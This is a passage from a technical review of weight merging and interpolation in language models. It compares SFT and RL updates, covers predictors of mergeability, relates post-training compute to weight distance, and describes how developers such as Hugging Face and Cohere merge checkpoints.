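| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With GRPO, the advantage fades much more slowly. At 99% accuracy it is still a fifth of its value at 50%.

The proof assumes that expected reward converges to that of the best policy, that rewards are bounded and, for GRPO, that they take only a limited set of values. The first assumption is the hardest to justify. Ren and colleagues cite a convergence proof, but that work's title refers to "(almost) locally optimal policies", which can fall short of the maximum. If a model gets stuck solving a question half the time, the advantage on that question stays large.

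Even if the advantage does vanish, the total update can still become large. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/n, for example, can add up to any distance if training continues. The contrast with SFT is also weaker than Ren and colleagues suggest when they describe SFT updates as having fixed intensity because no advantage scales them down. The gradient for a target token shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so a model that fits its SFT data closely also takes smaller steps.

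Wrong answers may also play a role. When Ren and colleagues set the advantage of every wrong answer to zero, the models averaged 68.8 instead of 73.4, and merging hurt their performance more. This comparison is cleaner than the one between SFT and RL because it holds the algorithm and the source of the answers fixed.

### Does orthogonality help or hurt?

The cosine similarity between two task vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, science, logic and code. The RL updates for different tasks had similarities of around 0.00001. The similarities between SFT updates ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value, and some, such as that between mathematics and code, were negative.

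Their explanation starts from the fact that GRPO's advantages for a group of answers add up to zero. Write Sₖ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer k, and S̄ for the average of these gradients over the group. Then

Σ Aₖ·Sₖ = Σ Aₖ·(Sₖ − S̄).

In RL, anything that all the answers in a group have in common drops out of the update. Zhu, Jin and colleagues use this to bound the inner product between two tasks' gradients. The RL bound depends on how much the gradients vary within a group, while the SFT bound depends on their full size, which is much larger.

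A small inner product doesn't prove that the gradients are orthogonal, because two very short vectors can have a small inner product while pointing in the same direction. To get orthogonality, Zhu, Jin and colleagues also assume that the remaining differences are independent between tasks. This may not hold, because the two tasks share one network, so the measured similarities are better evidence than the derivation.

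Orthogonal updates can also contain sign conflicts. The vectors (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.3) have a similarity of zero, but they change the second weight in opposite directions. Similarity is zero when agreements and conflicts balance, or when the vectors change different weights. Sparse RL updates make the second case common. In these experiments, about 20% of weights changed noticeably under RL and 93% under SFT. If the changes were unrelated, two RL updates would conflict at about 2% of the weights and two SFT updates at about 43%.

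Zhu, Jin and colleagues then merged the four updates for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They report that adding the RL updates retains 94% to 95% of the single-task scores, compared with 65% to 67% for the SFT updates. These percentages include what the starting model could already do. The next table gives the gain over the starting model, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Models | Gain, 1.5B | Share of single-task gain, 1.5B | Gain, 7B | Share of single-task gain, 7B |
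|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task RL | 9.2 | 100% | 6.5 | 100% |
| RL, mean of updates | 6.1 | 66% | 2.5 | 39% |
| RL, sum of updates | 6.6 | 71% | 3.3 | 52% |
| RL, TIES | 8.0 | 87% | 5.1 | 79% |
| Single-task SFT | 5.5 | 100% | 3.8 | 100% |
| SFT, mean of updates | −8.7 | none | −16.0 | none |
| SFT, sum of updates | −9.2 | none | −16.4 | none |

The RL updates can be combined, but they interfere with each other. Adding them loses 29% of the gain in the smaller model and 48% in the larger one, which wouldn't happen if the tasks were fully independent. TIES recovers much of this loss, so some of the interference must come from small or conflicting entries, despite the near-zero similarity.

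Removing one task's update from the sum gives better evidence that the tasks are separable. At 1.5 billion parameters, removing an update lowered accuracy on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised accuracy on the others by 0.6.

The SFT merges score well below the starting model. Some of the damage probably occurred before merging, since SFT on one task often hurt the others. In an earlier LoRA experiment, training on science reduced the logic score from 31% to 10%. The similarity of the SFT updates can't explain all of the loss, because only opposing updates conflict. Two updates that point in nearly the same direction change most weights in similar ways, so they should be easy to average.

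*Sparsity Curse*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, also finds that separately trained RLVR models have sparse, nearly orthogonal updates. It describes these updates as shortcuts that lie far apart in weight space and concludes that this makes merging fragile, whereas Zhu, Jin and colleagues treat the same geometry as the reason merging works.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each merge has to preserve. If two models learn the same skill through similar updates, averaging keeps what the updates share at nearly full strength. If the updates are orthogonal, averaging halves each one, and neither half may be enough. Orthogonality is more helpful when the models have different skills, because their updates can be added at full strength without cancelling each other. Wu, Li and colleagues' main example merges two models and tests them only on GSM8K, whereas Zhu, Jin and colleagues combine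 four different tasks from a common starting point.

Lost strength can't explain everything, though, because in Zhu, Jin and colleagues' experiments the mean keeps only a quarter of each update but does almost as well as the sum at 1.5 billion parameters. Neither paper varies the similarity of the updates while holding the tasks and training recipe fixed, so the effect of orthogonality itself remains uncertain.

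In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), Yuan, Shi and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results better. They study RL models trained for coding, tool use and long-context memory, and argue that merging methods designed for SFT don't suit sparse and uneven RL updates. When only one model changes a weight, a plain mean dilutes the change even though there is no conflict, while TIES keeps it in full. Avoiding this dilution may be why TIES helps RL merges so much. Wu, Li and colleagues object that these agents' updates are relatively dense and closer to those of SFT, so the results may not carry over to sparser RLVR models.

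### What predicts whether an update survives merging

An update's direction and length may matter less than the base model's existing knowledge. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai et al., 2026) defines an update's mergeability as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen other updates. A score of 1 means the update's effect survives every merge.

They first tested single facts, using 824 questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered incorrectly from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. For each question they trained a LoRA adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each successful adapter with random groups of the others.

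The best predictor of mergeability was the gap between the base model's probability for its preferred wrong answer and its probability for the correct one. Adapters that had to close a small gap survived merging more often. Mergeability had almost no rank correlation with the length of the update (0.10) or with its strongest singular direction (0.09).

They found a similar pattern in 81 adapters for whole tasks, all trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct and all at least 99% accurate before merging. Tasks on which the original model did better lost less accuracy. This result is less informative than the one for single facts, because a task on which the original model scores 80% has less accuracy to lose than one on which it scores 20%. Length distinguished only the least mergeable updates. Those in the lowest fifth of the mergeability scale had an average length of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73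 in the other four fifths, which showed no trend.

The choice of other models in the merge also mattered little. Rahamim and colleagues merged PopQA adapters that had perfect scores with partners from each part of the scale, and the accuracy of the perfect-scoring adapters hardly changed. This is surprising if conflict between particular pairs of updates causes most of the damage, though these adapters were small, each trained on one fact in a single layer. Resolving sign conflicts didn't help much in this setting either. With Qwen2.5-3B, more adapters scored high under plain averaging than under TIES, and fewer still did under KNOTS, a merging method designed for LoRA.

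A simple threshold could explain the role of prior knowledge. Let g be the probability gap in the base model, and suppose the full update shifts it by u in favour of the correct answer. If merging keeps a fraction c of the update and the shift is proportional, the answer is correct when

c·u > g, or c > g/u.

With u = 0.4, closing a gap of 0.05 takes an eighth of the update, while closing a gap of 0.3 takes three quarters. As this account predicts, the most mergeable adapters gave the correct answer a larger lead after training. The account could also help explain the RL results, because RL mostly strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time.

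The same threshold should apply between a base model and its aligned version, with λ in place of c. Abilities the base model almost has would then appear at small λ, and new abilities would appear only near the aligned end. Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its reasoning version fit this pattern. The base model scored 55% on GSM8K and 3% on AIME'25. At λ = 0.3, the interpolated model had 88% of the gain on GSM8K but only half of the gain on AIME'25. Differences between the two tests could also explain this contrast. Rahamim and colleagues tested only merges of several adapters.

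## Whether the limits tighten as post-training compute grows

A longer post-training run can move a model's weights further from its base, but different uses of extra compute move them by different amounts. Developers can use it to train on more tokens, take more optimiser steps, generate more answers during RL or train a larger model.

### How compute relates to distance

More tokens matter mainly because they usually mean more updates. If the batch size stays at a million tokens, training on ten times as many tokens takes ten times as many updates. If the batch size also grows tenfold, the number of updates stays the same, and how far the weights move from the base model then depends mostly on the learning rate.

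In RL, much of the compute goes into rollouts, the answers that the model writes before each update. If a team quadruples the number of answers per question but still makes one update per batch of questions, generation takes four times as much compute. The updates become less noisy, but their number doesn't change. Longer answers also take more compute without adding updates.

As the model improves, a smaller share of its rollouts contributes to training. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to each question and replaces any question whose answers all get the same score, since it would add nothing to the update. A model that is right half the time needs almost no replacements. At 90% accuracy, it has to attempt about 1.8 times as many questions as the update uses, and at 99% about 13 times as many. Compute per update therefore rises steeply, without giving any reason to expect larger updates.

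Each update takes more compute in a larger model, but the model's distance from its base isn't directly comparable with a smaller model's. If every weight changes by the same typical amount, distance grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 32 billion parameters moves 2.1 times as far as one with 7 billion. The effect on the loss depends on the curvature term ΔᵀHΔ, which needn't grow in the same way.

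Model size alone doesn't seem to stop weight averaging from working. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance, reports gains from averaging checkpoints in models of various sizes, the largest with over 100 billion parameters. Those checkpoints came from pretraining at a constant learning rate, so the result is weak evidence about averaging a base model with its aligned version. When Hu and colleagues interpolated between base and aligned models, the gains grew with size in Gemma but not in Qwen2.5.

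The type of training matters too. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), more post-training compute raised a vision-language model's accuracy under RL and lowered it under SFT. The models' distances from their starting points may not follow the same pattern as their accuracy.

### Post-training data and compute in open models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) breaks down in detail the time it took to train the Allen Institute for AI's open 32-billion-parameter model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives token counts for a later, related 7-billion-parameter model, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives them for a 3-billion-parameter model.

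| Model | Stage | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT | 45.4 billion tokens |
| Olmo Hybrid Think | SFT | 47.6 billion tokens |
| Olmo Hybrid Instruct | SFT | 3.4 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3 | Reasoning training before SFT | about 140 billion tokens (four passes) |
| SmolLM3 | SFT | about 8 billion tokens (four passes) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | SFT | four parallel runs of 36 hours, each on 256 GPUs |
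| Olmo 3 32B Think | RL | about 5 days |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Further RL | 21 days on 224 GPUs |

The further RL for Olmo 3.1 took about 4,700 GPU-days, three times as much as all four SFT runs together and about 12% as much as the main pretraining run. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that SFT used about 3% of the post-training compute for the earlier OLMo 2 models. The rest went to DPO and RL, including rollouts.

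These shares are a poor guide to how far each stage moved the weights, since SFT usually changes far more weights than RL does. The closest measurement of movement against training length is still from Horoi and colleagues, who found that the typical weight change grew much more slowly than the number of steps.

Reasoning data makes SFT much longer. Olmo Hybrid's Think version used 14 times as many SFT tokens as its Instruct version, mainly because its examples were about ten times as long. Both used batches of a million tokens and the same learning rate, so the Think version also took about 14 times as many updates. If the updates' directions were unrelated, the longer run would move the weights about 3.7 times as far, and the upper bound on the loss deviation, κ‖Δ‖²/8, would be 14 times as large for the same κ. If every update pointed in the same direction, the bound would be 196 times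 as large. The actual deviation could still be small in either case.

The length of the line also depends on which checkpoint counts as the base. For SmolLM3, the line covers preference training plus nearly 150 billion tokens if it starts just before reasoning training, but only about 8 billion tokens if it starts just after. Olmo 3's developers included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of base training, so the model had moved some of the way towards an assistant before post-training began.

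Developers of closed frontier models disclose much less about post-training, and the figures for open models aren't a sound basis for estimating theirs.

### Does longer pretraining make a model more fragile?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They fine-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

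The pretrained model kept improving with more pretraining data, but its fine-tuned versions eventually got worse. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

The learning rate fell during that pretraining run, so the later checkpoints differed in more than the amount of data. To remove this difference, the team pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each time reducing the learning rate to zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, perplexity on web text rose more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. With enough noise or a high enough learning rate, the models with the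 most pretraining ended up worse than models with less.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network of width d. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, so noise of variance γ² adds a further 2dγ²σ to the loss. If 2dγ² is 0.2, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss after noise by 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. The network learns its strongest features first, so only weak ones remain late in training, and the added sensitivity can then outweigh the benefit of learning them.

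A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have trained for long enough. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the larger model would need about 17 trillion to reach the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The experiments also didn't include RL.

Their results bear directly on fine-tuning but only indirectly on interpolation. They measure how much worse a model gets when its weights move, which on a base-to-aligned line is the gap between the endpoints rather than a barrier. Suppose the loss on ordinary text is flat at the base model and has constant upward curvature h:

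f(λ) = f(0) + hλ²/2.

Doubling the base model's sensitivity, h, doubles the damage at the aligned model, but the midpoint always has a quarter of that damage. Averaging the weights therefore removes three quarters of the damage whatever the value of h, and this is a larger absolute amount when h is larger. Greater sensitivity could make interpolation break down if it came with downward curvature between the endpoints, but neither the noise tests nor the fine-tuning tests measure that curvature.

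SmolLM3 is limited evidence that heavy pretraining doesn't rule out averaging. Its developers found a useful merge even though it was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. OLMo-1B's decline began at 2,500 tokens per parameter.

### What developers merge in practice

After SFT, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO. Scores improved in mathematics, coding and conversation but fell on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in very long inputs. Hugging Face traced the drop mainly to the earlier reasoning training. It averaged several preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with a mid-training checkpoint that handled long inputs well. The merge worked best with a weight of 0.9 on the preference-trained average and 0.1 on the mid-training checkpoint, which corresponds to λ = 0.9. The merged model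 recovered the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face released it as the final version.

This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small step. If the score changed linearly with λ, merging at λ = 0.9 would recover 10% of the loss. Under the quadratic curve above, it would recover 19%. Averaging the preference-trained checkpoints may have recovered some of the loss before the second merge. The score may also depend on a threshold, where handling long inputs slightly better makes many answers correct. Scores at other values of λ could distinguish these explanations, but Hugging Face doesn't report any. It also uses "mid-training" for both the long-context and reasoning stages, so it's unclear how much training separates the endpoints of the interpolation.

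Models are often merged to improve how they handle long inputs. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that specialised versions of a 111-billion-parameter model lost some of this ability because they were trained mostly on short texts. Merging one of them with the model it started from recovered "a significant proportion" of the lost ability and kept the new one, though Cohere gives no figure. Arcee AI's *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* also describes combining merging with distillation for this purpose.

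Most of the merging in Command A combined specialised versions of the model, called experts. Cohere trained six experts with SFT from one instruction-following model and merged them. It then trained six more from the merged model with preference or reward-based methods and merged those. The team searched for the merging weights by hand. Raising an expert's weight usually improved performance in its domain, but the effect on other domains was much less predictable. On most reasoning benchmarks, the final model scored within a few percentage points of the reasoning expert. More complex methods, including spherical interpolation and task vectors, gave no significant improvement over a linear merge.

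Ettinger and colleagues list merging Olmo 3 32B models after two parallel runs late in base training and again after SFT. The two parallel runs were siblings, so merging them didn't move the weights back towards an earlier model. Evaluating, merging and checking the SFT models took about 12 hours in total.

The 2026 accounts are more mixed. Averaging recovered less than half of the Indic reasoning model's losses and brought L20-Edu-135M no clear benefit.

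Published recipes probably make merging look more reliable than it is. Teams have little reason to describe merges they tried and rejected, and reports on released models usually give only the value of λ that worked best. These reports show that some merges are useful, but not how often merging fails or how wide the useful range of λ is.

### Interpolating over shorter stretches

If the line from base to aligned weights has a barrier, a developer can interpolate from a later checkpoint instead. How much this helps depends on the path training took. Suppose a run has four parts of equal length. If all four point in the same direction, each is a quarter as long as the whole line, and the ceiling on its loss deviation is a sixteenth as high for the same κ. If their directions are unrelated, each is half as long as the whole line, and the ceiling is a quarter as high.

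A shorter line can also recover less, because moving the reference later gives up the abilities lost before that point.

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by interpolating repeatedly during training, as WARP does in RLHF, because each new round can adapt to the interpolated model. But the model may need more rounds to learn the same behaviour, and the method doesn't work for a finished model whose intermediate checkpoints no longer exist.

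Interpolation can also be of little use when the models are too close together. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, found that averaging checkpoints helped while the learning rate was constant, but the gains shrank sharply once the rate began to fall. They attribute this to the checkpoints becoming too similar.

### Averaging with the base before RL

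Averaging can also prepare a model for further training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned EvoLM-4B on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs at the same constant learning rate, then trained both models with GRPO. The 32-epoch model had a slightly higher average score than the 2-epoch model before RL (10.0 against 9.1) but a lower one afterward (14.9 against 17.0).

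The long SFT run had made the model overconfident. The average entropy of its next-token predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after two epochs. During RL, its gradients were larger but its weights moved less. RL also changed the weights much less than SFT had, so it was unlikely to undo the SFT changes by itself.

Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the 32-epoch model and its base equally (λ = 0.5) before starting RL. In a second version, they also identified the neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions and reset them to their base values, which moves the model off the straight line between the two sets of weights. The next table gives scores after RL. The general tests are GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MMLU-Pro.

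| Model at the start of RL | Mathematics | General tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base, neurons reset | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |

Averaging alone recovered most of the loss in mathematics. The general scores are harder to interpret because most are below chance, which is about 25% on GPQA-Diamond and ARC-Challenge and 10% on MMLU-Pro. Many answers probably had the wrong format, so the gains may reflect better formatting more than better knowledge.

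The average stayed between 16.6 and 17.0 for λ between 0.4 and 0.55, but fell to 15.8 at 0.6. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent. Averaging and resetting neurons before RL raised its score on retail tasks from 70.3 to 77.0, close to the 78.3 of a moderately trained model, but lowered its score on airline tasks from 19.9 to 17.5.

An interpolated model can therefore be a poor assistant and still a good starting point for RL. Averaging and resetting lowered EvoLM-4B's score before RL from 10.0 to 5.4, yet the model reached the highest average in the table after RL. A developer without the resources for another RL run would be left with the weaker model. Going too far back towards the base could also prevent RL from working. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, every attempt to train the base Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with RL failed without SFT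 first, because the model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn useful rewards.

The method also requires the base weights, which aren't always public. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba didn't release a base model for Qwen3 32B. Averaging alone only brought the 32-epoch model back to the average score of the 2-epoch model, which was trained with a sixteenth of the SFT, so it didn't turn the extra SFT into an advantage.

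Averaging also adds no new training data, so it may recover less than further training such as distillation, as happened with the Indic model. Testing a merge can also take far more work than making it. Cohere used 500 metrics to guide Command A's development and describes evaluation as a significant bottleneck.

Command A also needed more training after merging, partly to fix faults that merging had introduced. Cohere found that this final stage did the most to make the model's responses safe and helpful. A developer who merged after that stage would have to test the model's safety again.
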